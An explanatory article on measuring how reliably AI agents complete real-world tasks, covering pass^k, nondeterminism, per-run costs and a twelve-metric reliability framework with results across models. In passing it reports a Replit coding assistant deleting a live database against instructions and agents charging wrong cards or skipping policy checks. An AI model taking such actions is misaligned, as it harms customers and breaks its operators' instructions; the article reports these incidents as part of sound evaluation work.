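# How reliable autonomous AI agents are on real-world tasks, and how counting cost changes the answer

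## What are AI agents, and why is a single success rate not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Tools let it look up a record, run code or send a message, and the loop returns each result to the model so it can act again until it finishes the task or something stops it. Software teams use agents to fix bugs, and customer-service departments use them to handle refunds and bookings. Researchers usually compare agents by success rate (also called accuracy), the average share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Success rates have risen fast, but they leave out much of what a buyer would want to know before giving an agent real work.

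### One task from start to finish

Take a passenger who wants to change a flight. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a mock airline for tasks like this one, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in its database. The agent has thirteen tools for reading and changing those records, and a policy document that it must follow. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one task the customer holds a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow anyone to change. A run that goes well looks roughly like this:

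1. The customer asks to move to another flight.
2. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation, and the tool returns the booking with its fare class.
3. The agent turns down the change, because of the policy, and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one.
4. The customer agrees, and the agent calls one tool to cancel and another to book.
5. The conversation ends with the database in a new state: the old reservation cancelled, the new one in place.

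One complete attempt of this kind is a run. (Some researchers call it a rollout or a trajectory.)

At each turn, the model receives one long text containing the policy, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far. It then produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some of these tokens name a tool and give the details to pass to it. An ordinary program recognises the tool call, executes it, adds the result to the text and starts the model again, so the model never accesses the database directly. The program also controls how often to retry a failed call and when to give up. Together, the program, the prompts and the tools make up the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a chain of state, output, action, observation and new state, and the model performs only the first step, from state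 to output.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as that pair. The scaffold can affect the score a lot. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment in which another researcher, Lewis, kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed the text the model received. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

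### Why the same task can end differently

For every token it produces, a model computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder picks one. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent can look up the order (64% probability), escalate the case to a human (20%), ask a question (14%) or refuse the request (2%). If the decoder draws at random from those probabilities, about one run in three starts with something other than the lookup. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities, giving the lookup 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the decoder always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

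In practice it doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the order of the additions matter. For example, a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20). A server that hosts a language model processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the result of one request depends slightly on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

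That difference is harmless in a chatbot, but in an agent one changed token can become a different tool call, which returns different data that every later step depends on. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. This variation also affects whether agents complete their tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same coding model twice at temperature zero on 980 web-development tasks, and 113 of them (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. Some models vary more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web-development benchmark, repeated its evaluation three times, and the overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the average over a whole benchmark can stay steady while individual tasks flip in both directions.

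Engineers can remove some of this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard code. This makes the model repeatable, but the conditions the agent works in still vary. Seats sell out, websites time out, and customers phrase the same request in different ways. While testing agents for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some providers even replace a model without notice while keeping its name.

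Temperature zero is also not always a good setting. DeepSWE-preview, an open model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Many of the newer models, which reason at length before they answer, don't let users set the temperature. And an agent that does exactly the same thing on every run may get the same booking wrong every time.

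### What a run costs

Companies that host models charge by the token. OpenAI has separate rates for input tokens, cached input (text that the server has recently processed and can reuse) and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest public model in November 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. On OpenAI's price list from before the release of GPT-6.2 in mid-November 2026, the largest GPT-6 model costs a hundred times as much per token as the smallest.

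The loop makes the bill grow faster than the work. A model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple scaffold sends the whole history again at every turn. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, a paper from the AI vendor Writer, set out the arithmetic. If the fixed instructions take S tokens and each turn adds m tokens to the history, then k turns require roughly kS + m × k(k − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. At Fable 5.2's prices, and ignoring any charge for writing to the cache, the bill comes to:

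| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens sent | 580,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Input cost with no caching | $4.64 | $15.68 |
| Input cost with 90% read from the cache | $0.57 | $1.92 |
| Output cost | $0.40 | $0.80 |

Doubling the number of turns more than triples the input cost, and caching affects the total cost more than the model's output does. Whether caching works depends largely on the scaffold and the service that hosts the model. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave two agents the same job on the same hosted model. They calculated that one cost $0.08 a run and the other $1.86, mostly because the server could reuse far more of the cheaper agent's input. Cutting tokens does not reliably lower the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned raised the cost by 7%, because the agent used extra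 turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Retries and dead ends add to this, and the customer pays for them whether or not the task succeeds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four times on each of 500 programming tasks. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Models also tended to use more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved. The researchers think this is probably because models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

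### How a benchmark turns runs into a score

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a rule for grading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the example of SWE-bench, where the tasks are real problem reports from software projects and automated tests decide whether the agent's change to the code passes. For the mock airline, Yao and colleagues instead wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. A run passes if the database ends in that state and the agent has told the customer everything it had to, however the conversation was worded. This makes grading quick and objective, but it doesn't check everything the agent did along the way. An agent that processes a return without asking for the customer's confirmation breaks the policy and can still pass.

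The success rate is the percentage of passes across all tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers compute it from a single run per task.

If an airline knows only that an agent completes 60% of booking tasks, it can't tell whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow. The agent might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 60% chance of success on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first kind of agent would succeed every time on 60% of tasks, and the second on about 8%. The airline would have to run tasks repeatedly to find out which kind it has. The first is much easier to use, because staff can learn which requests not to give it.

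The 60% also doesn't show how serious each failure was. An agent that declines to book and hands the passenger to a human has failed, and so has one that books the wrong flight. Kapoor and colleagues read the logs of agents on airline tasks and found that some had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability separately from how often an agent succeeds. Its definition covers how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, and it includes the severity of failures. The paper cites a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. A benchmark would count that as one failed task, the same as a misplaced comma in an answer.

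The airline also does not know what it would pay. If an agent costs $1 an attempt and works 60% of the time, each success costs about $1.67, assuming it costs nothing to check which attempts worked. A second agent that costs $5 an attempt and works 65% of the time costs about $7.69 per success. The better buy depends on how much a failure costs the airline, but a ranking by success rate alone would put the second agent first without showing the price.

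### When someone checks the work, and when nobody does

How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. In assistance, someone does, as when a programmer reads an agent's change before accepting it. In automation, the output is the final action, as when a customer-service agent issues a refund directly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review explains why coding assistants have spread so widely despite their errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

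Assistance can save less time than it seems to, because someone has to check the agent's work. Suppose the airline receives 1,000 change requests a day and its agent gets 90% of them right. Under automation, about 100 passengers a day have something go wrong. Under assistance, a clerk can catch those errors, but must check all 1,000 requests if nothing flags the bad ones in advance. If checking a booking takes nearly as long as making it, the agent saves almost no time. Software development often avoids this problem because automated tests do part of the checking quickly. An agent that could flag its own doubtful results would help the clerk a great deal, even if its success rate stayed the same.

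Agents' scores keep rising. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for the next version, Fable 5.2. Yet in a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, people named unreliability, including the burden of checking AI's output, more often than any other concern about AI. The study asked about AI in general and came out before the newest agents, so some of the complaints may be out of date. People may also hand over harder work as agents improve and so keep meeting failures, or benchmarks may overstate what agents can do outside them. Finally, success rates may have risen much faster than reliability, which would be the most serious problem for anyone who hopes to leave an agent unsupervised.

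## What makes an agent reliable, and how is it measured?

Researchers test how steady an agent is by running it several times on each task, and they summarise the results in one of two ways. The older measure, pass@k, comes from work on code-writing models and is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced the other, pass^k ("pass hat k"), with τ-bench. It is the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged across tasks.

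The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can pick out the good attempts. A programmer with automated tests can generate ten solutions and keep one that passes, so pass@k is a fair guide to the result. An airline can't process a refund ten times and keep the best attempt, because every attempt reaches a customer. Yao and colleagues therefore argued that customer service needs pass^k.

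Together, the two measures distinguish agents that an airline couldn't tell apart by success rate alone. Suppose two agents both complete 80% of runs on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
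| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Agent B succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and fails five times in a row with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. Retrying therefore almost always gets Agent B to succeed, provided someone notices the failures, but it never helps Agent A. The gap between their pass^k scores widens with more runs, and pass^20 is still 0.80 for Agent A but about 0.01 for Agent B.

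Real agents fall between the two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so it was much closer to Agent A. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the other 78%.

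### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the share of successful runs to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting groups of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that is 56 groups out of 252, or 0.22, compared with 0.33 from raising 0.8 to the fifth power.

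The order of averaging also matters. Milletarì and Kundu compute pass^k for each task and then average across tasks. Averaging the success rates first and then raising the result to the power k gives 0.33 for both Agent A and Agent B, which hides the difference pass^k is meant to measure.

Running each task more times also can't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, and the standard error of the average success rate was 0.073. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have calculated 0.025 and been far too confident about how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind.

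Both measures assume that runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share conditions, such as the prompt template or the state of a cache. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all days and has a 60% chance of success on the others, perhaps because server performance varies. Its average success rate is 80%, but the chance that five runs on the same day all succeed is 54%, compared with 33% for independent runs. A tester who does all five runs in one afternoon may therefore overestimate the agent's reliability.

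Even a perfect estimate of pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how consistent it is. An agent that always solves the same three tasks out of ten and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 0.30, slightly below Agent B's, although its results never vary. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that separate how an agent fails from how often it fails.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

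Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a set period and under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents. There is no agreement on what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody knows what mix of tasks an agent will face, and the software and data around it keep changing.

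So they looked at what engineers check in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and chemical plants, and found four concerns that kept coming up:

- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance, or at least from its stated confidence, when it will fail.
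- Safety is how much harm its failures do.

They left out uptime and ease of repair because those depend mostly on the servers that host an agent, not on how it behaves.

Twelve metrics measure the four concerns. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, an essay about the work, that they chose the metrics before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the selection.

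The researchers tested agents on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with a verified answer key and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions and then again under altered ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, which removes one source of variation. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings people normally use.

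### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, the score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B, with p = 0.8 on every task, has a true score of 0.36. In a test with five runs per task, Agent B would average about 0.49, because all five runs would happen to succeed on about a third of its tasks.

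The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The old formula divided the variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. It calculated the variance of K runs by dividing by K − 1, the usual correction for estimating a wider population's variance from a small sample. For pass/fail results, that variance always equals K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p). With four successes in five runs, the variance is 0.20 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25. The program replaced negative scores with zero, so every task with mixed results scored zero, whether the split was four to one or three to two. The average was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the mistake.

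Changing only the divisor from K − 1 to K would have made the ratio exactly 1, so mixed results would still have scored zero. The corrected formula also compares the variance with 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. The score is then 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)².

Two further metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average difference in these frequencies across all pairs of runs, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second compares the order of actions. It is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list and subtracted from 1. For example, an airline agent might look up a booking, cancel it and book a new flight in one run, but book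 the new flight before cancelling the old one in the next. The first metric is 1 because both runs contain the same actions. The second is only 0.33 because two of the three steps must be substituted. The order matters if the agent crashes after the second step, because the passenger would have no ticket in the first run and two in the second.

Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of the same task. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). They then average the CVs, and the score is exp(−average CV). An agent whose runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of $0.50 scores 0.61 on cost. An agent that costs exactly $20 every time scores 1, because the score depends only on how much the cost varies. The paper's appendix restricts the comparison to successful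 runs, so that an agent doesn't score lower just because it gives up early on some runs.

### Robustness

All three robustness metrics have the same form. The researchers measure accuracy under normal conditions, measure it again after changing something, and divide:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change.

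To measure fault robustness, the researchers wrapped each tool call in a program that triggered a fault with probability 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%, with the rest including rate limits, lost connections and garbled replies. The test may have been milder than the 0.2 probability suggests. The paper describes agents retrying after a fault, but in its pseudocode the wrapper itself retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees the fault. If the experiment ran that way, a fault reached the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and in a run with 20 calls the agent had about a one-in-three chance of seeing any fault. That could help explain why most models scored close to 1.

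*Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, ran a harsher test and found a clear effect when it made up to 60% of calls to its simulated services fail or stall. The chance of at least one success in three runs (pass@3) hardly changed, but the chance of three successes (pass^3) fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of three models in the main test, the gap between the two grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Average accuracy always lies between pass^3 and pass@3, so a ratio of accuracies can understate how much consistency an agent loses when its tools fail.

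Environment robustness is how well an agent handles changes in format that don't change the meaning. In the airline tasks, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. An agent that understands the data should cope with changes like these, which companies make to their systems without warning.

For the prompt robustness test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept up this style for the rest of the conversation. The paraphrases were supposed to preserve the meaning exactly, but at least one of the paper's examples doesn't. The original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the paraphrase was "whats the population of paris", so the agent no longer had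 to identify the city. Errors like this make the task easier, and a paraphrase that dropped a detail would make it harder, so the metric may partly measure the quality of the paraphrases.

### Predictability

After each run, the researchers showed the agent its full history and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Three metrics compare these ratings with the actual outcomes.

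Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, and the score is 1 minus this error. If an agent reports 90% confidence on 20 tasks and completes 14 of them, or 70%, that bin has a gap of 0.20.

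Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent's confidence was higher for the success. A score of 1 means every success ranked above every failure, and random guessing would score 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. With confidence c between 0 and 1, and an outcome y of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². (Statisticians usually call the average itself the Brier score, so that lower is better.)

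Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that review code. One reports 70% confidence in everything. The other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the scores are:

| | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. With the second agent, a reviewer could catch every error by checking only the low-confidence answers. Of the twelve metrics, discrimination matters most to the airline clerk, who would otherwise have to check all 1,000 requests a day.

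The researchers asked the agent how confident it was, rather than using more sophisticated methods such as reading the model's internal probabilities or training a separate predictor, because most companies that rent a frontier model have no access to its internals. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that self-reported confidence depends on how the question is worded. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the method can go badly wrong. It applied four of the metrics to agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The agents, running models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It followed the number of error messages the agents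 had met, which had no relation to whether they succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues' prompts ask the agent to consider such errors, so if Nadgir and colleagues used similar wording, the question itself may have caused some of the problem.

### Safety

Safety here refers only to whether an agent follows the rules of its job and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. On τ-bench, the rules include verifying a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Skipping the identity check is a violation even if the caller is the account holder, because it would also let an impostor into the account.

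The twelfth metric, harm severity, covers only the tasks with violations. Each task gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means less harm.

A language model, GPT-4o, makes both judgements by reading the record of each run. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that the results therefore depend on the judge's own reliability, which the paper doesn't establish. The scale is also lenient with scores of 6 to 8 out of 10. The judge's instructions describe them as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion to weights treats them as medium and halves their weight.

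### Combining the metrics into one score

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a single reliability score, the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of its outcome, trajectory and resource parts, and the two metrics for trajectory (the agent's steps) count as one part. Robustness is the average of its three ratios. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because the Brier score already reflects calibration and discrimination.

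These choices give the Brier score a third of the weight in the overall score and outcome consistency only a ninth. If Agent B became as consistent as Agent A and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by just 0.07, even though an airline would probably consider it usable only after that change.

An agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of its chance of a violation and the average severity of its violations. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. The researchers leave safety out of the overall average because rare disasters barely affect an average. An agent that wiped a database on one task in a hundred, and broke no other rules, would score 0.99. They recommend making safety a requirement, whatever the agent's other scores.

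The same reasoning could apply to the other dimensions. Steady costs don't make an agent safe to leave unsupervised if it can't tell its successes from its failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same measures but doesn't combine them into a single score. Instead, testers set a minimum for each result before the runs begin. This suits a company deciding whether to use an agent, while a single score is more convenient for tracking progress across many models.

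### Objections to the definitions

An agent that fails every task scores 1 for outcome consistency. If it also reports zero confidence every time, its calibration and Brier scores are perfect, and if it never acts, it can't break a rule by taking an action. Because these metrics separate reliability from success, a reliability score is meaningless without the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues ask for the two to be reported together.

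Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do at 80%. They accept that measuring reliability would be redundant for a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. In their essay, they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. For an airline with 1,000 requests a day, that range runs from one error a day to one every hundred days.

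The objection is stronger than the reply suggests, though, because the metrics depend partly on accuracy. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds on 50% of runs can have any outcome consistency from 0 to 1, but at 90% it can't score below 0.64, and at 99% it can't score below 0.96. Similarly, an agent that always reports its true average success rate as its confidence, but can't tell which tasks it will fail, gets a Brier score of 0.75 when it succeeds half the time and 0.91 when it succeeds 90% of the time. So above 50%, rising accuracy tends to raise the reliability score even if agents get no better at anything else. A finding of slow progress in reliability is therefore harder to dismiss than a finding of fast progress.

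Consistency is also not always desirable. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and an agent that knows several routes to a solution may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or drop the ones that don't fit. That works for a company that knows what it needs, but the PREreview reviewer noted that the paper doesn't give much guidance on how to choose the weights. Vendors could also pick weights that favour their own products, unless someone fixes the weights before the results come in. An airline, for example, might decide in advance to ignore the order in which an agent takes its steps, require an outcome consistency of at least 0.9, and reject any agent that charges the wrong card even once during testing.

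## Have agents become more reliable as they have become more accurate?

Agents have become more reliable, but their reliability has risen less than their accuracy, and much of the measured gain follows from the higher accuracy itself. The main evidence is the mid-2026 final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each tested on GAIA and on the 26 checked airline tasks. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Princeton University's tracker still lists the same 15, so these measurements don't cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

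Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that two years of progress brought only small improvements in reliability.

### What improved and what didn't

Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages give these scores for the airline tasks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
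|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Consistency changed least among the measures that had room to change. The percentages fit three runs of each task rather than the five the paper describes, because 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 and no whole number out of 130 gives it. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Accuracy almost quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by only two, a drop that could easily be chance. In Princeton's older table, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*,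 which predates the correction to the formula, the share of tasks on which every run agreed ranged from 31% to 77% across 13 agents.

The agents' steps also varied. Every model was more consistent in which actions it took (0.77 to 0.90, averaged over both benchmarks) than in the order it took them (0.58 to 0.78). Costs were hardest to predict on GAIA, where resource consistency ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, or a standard deviation of roughly 62% to 26% of the average.

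Faulty tools had little effect on 12 of the 15 models, which kept at least 95% of their accuracy, although the test may have been milder than intended. Paraphrased instructions reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the top-ranked agent kept only 77% of its accuracy, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues think paraphrasing matters less on the airline tasks because a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error grows with later steps.

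Agents have become much better at estimating how often they succeed overall (calibration), but whether they have become better at telling which of their answers are wrong (discrimination) depends on the benchmark. Discrimination rose on the airline tasks from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, as the table shows. On GAIA it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 between those models, from 0.75 to 0.72 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and from 0.77 to 0.57 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that the simulated customer's replies give an airline agent clues about how it is doing, which a web search doesn't. It is also possible that newer agents have stopped making the obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to notice.

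For the airline clerk, the useful test is whether accuracy rises when the agent hands over the cases it is least sure of. Rabanser and colleagues found that it didn't for most models on the airline tasks, and they name only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modestly better than chance. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 looks more promising, but it is based on only 16 failed runs.

Rule-breaking became much rarer. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its airline runs, and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. The average severity of violations fell only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. At GPT-5.5's rate, an airline with 1,000 requests a day would have about 64 violations a day.

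### How small is "small"?

A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 sounds minor next to one from 17% to 80%, but the two scales have different starting points. Reliability began at 0.69, so it could rise by 0.31 at most, and the best agent has covered more than half of that distance. A fairer comparison takes an older and a newer model from the same company and asks how much of the shortfall from a perfect score has gone. These figures average the two benchmarks:

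| | Accuracy | Errors removed | Reliability | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 52.8% to 80.0% | 58% | 0.73 to 0.85 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 62.2% to 79.1% | 45% | 0.80 to 0.84 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 46.7% to 71.1% | 46% | 0.76 to 0.84 | 33% |

Reliability still lags behind accuracy in all three pairs, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. Anthropic's pair looks worse, because the more accurate model is slightly less reliable. The tracker's top two rows appear to be Claude Opus 4.5, with 74.6% accuracy and a reliability of 0.87, and Opus 4.7, with 79.0% and 0.86.

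The way the score is calculated also limits how much improvement it shows. Claude 3 Haiku already had a robustness of 0.92, so perfect robustness would have added less than 0.03 to its overall score. A harder test would have left more room for progress. The score excludes safety, which rose on the airline tasks from 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.96 for GPT-5.5. Including safety as a fourth, equally weighted part would widen the gap between those two models by about 0.06.

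A stronger argument in the other direction is that nearly all of the rise came from predictability, which can improve with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at judging whether it succeeded. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every run would have a Brier score of 0.35 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on the airline tasks and 0.84 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's (80.8%). The models' real scores were 0.38 and 0.82. Since the Brier score counts for a third of overall reliability, the change from 0.35 to 0.84 would raise overall reliability by 0.16, the same as the actual difference between the two models (0.70 against 0.86).

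Some models have clearly learned to match their confidence to their accuracy. The top-ranked agent on GAIA has a calibration score of 0.97, and would have scored about 0.79 if it had always reported 90% confidence. But for Gemini 3.5 Flash, higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. Calling the overall improvement "small" therefore understates the change in the score, but it is about right for the consistent results and warnings before failure that an airline would want from an unsupervised agent.

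The researchers found that reliability gains also varied by benchmark, from moderate on the airline tasks to barely any on GAIA. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy was as reliable (0.82) as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 76.2% accuracy. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 has a higher reliability score on GAIA than GPT-5.2 (0.79 against 0.72), mostly because GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy when tools failed. The tracker's summary describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable there than its predecessor, so the summary presumably refers to the version with more reasoning.

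Errors in the answer key can change a reliability score as much as a new model does. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a reliability of 0.74 on the original airline tasks and 0.81 on the checked ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 0.05 ahead of it on the checked tasks. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently looks overconfident if it is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. With two benchmarks, one of them 26 tasks long, differences of this size between models don't mean much. Rabanser and colleagues called their findings tentative when they published the preprint.

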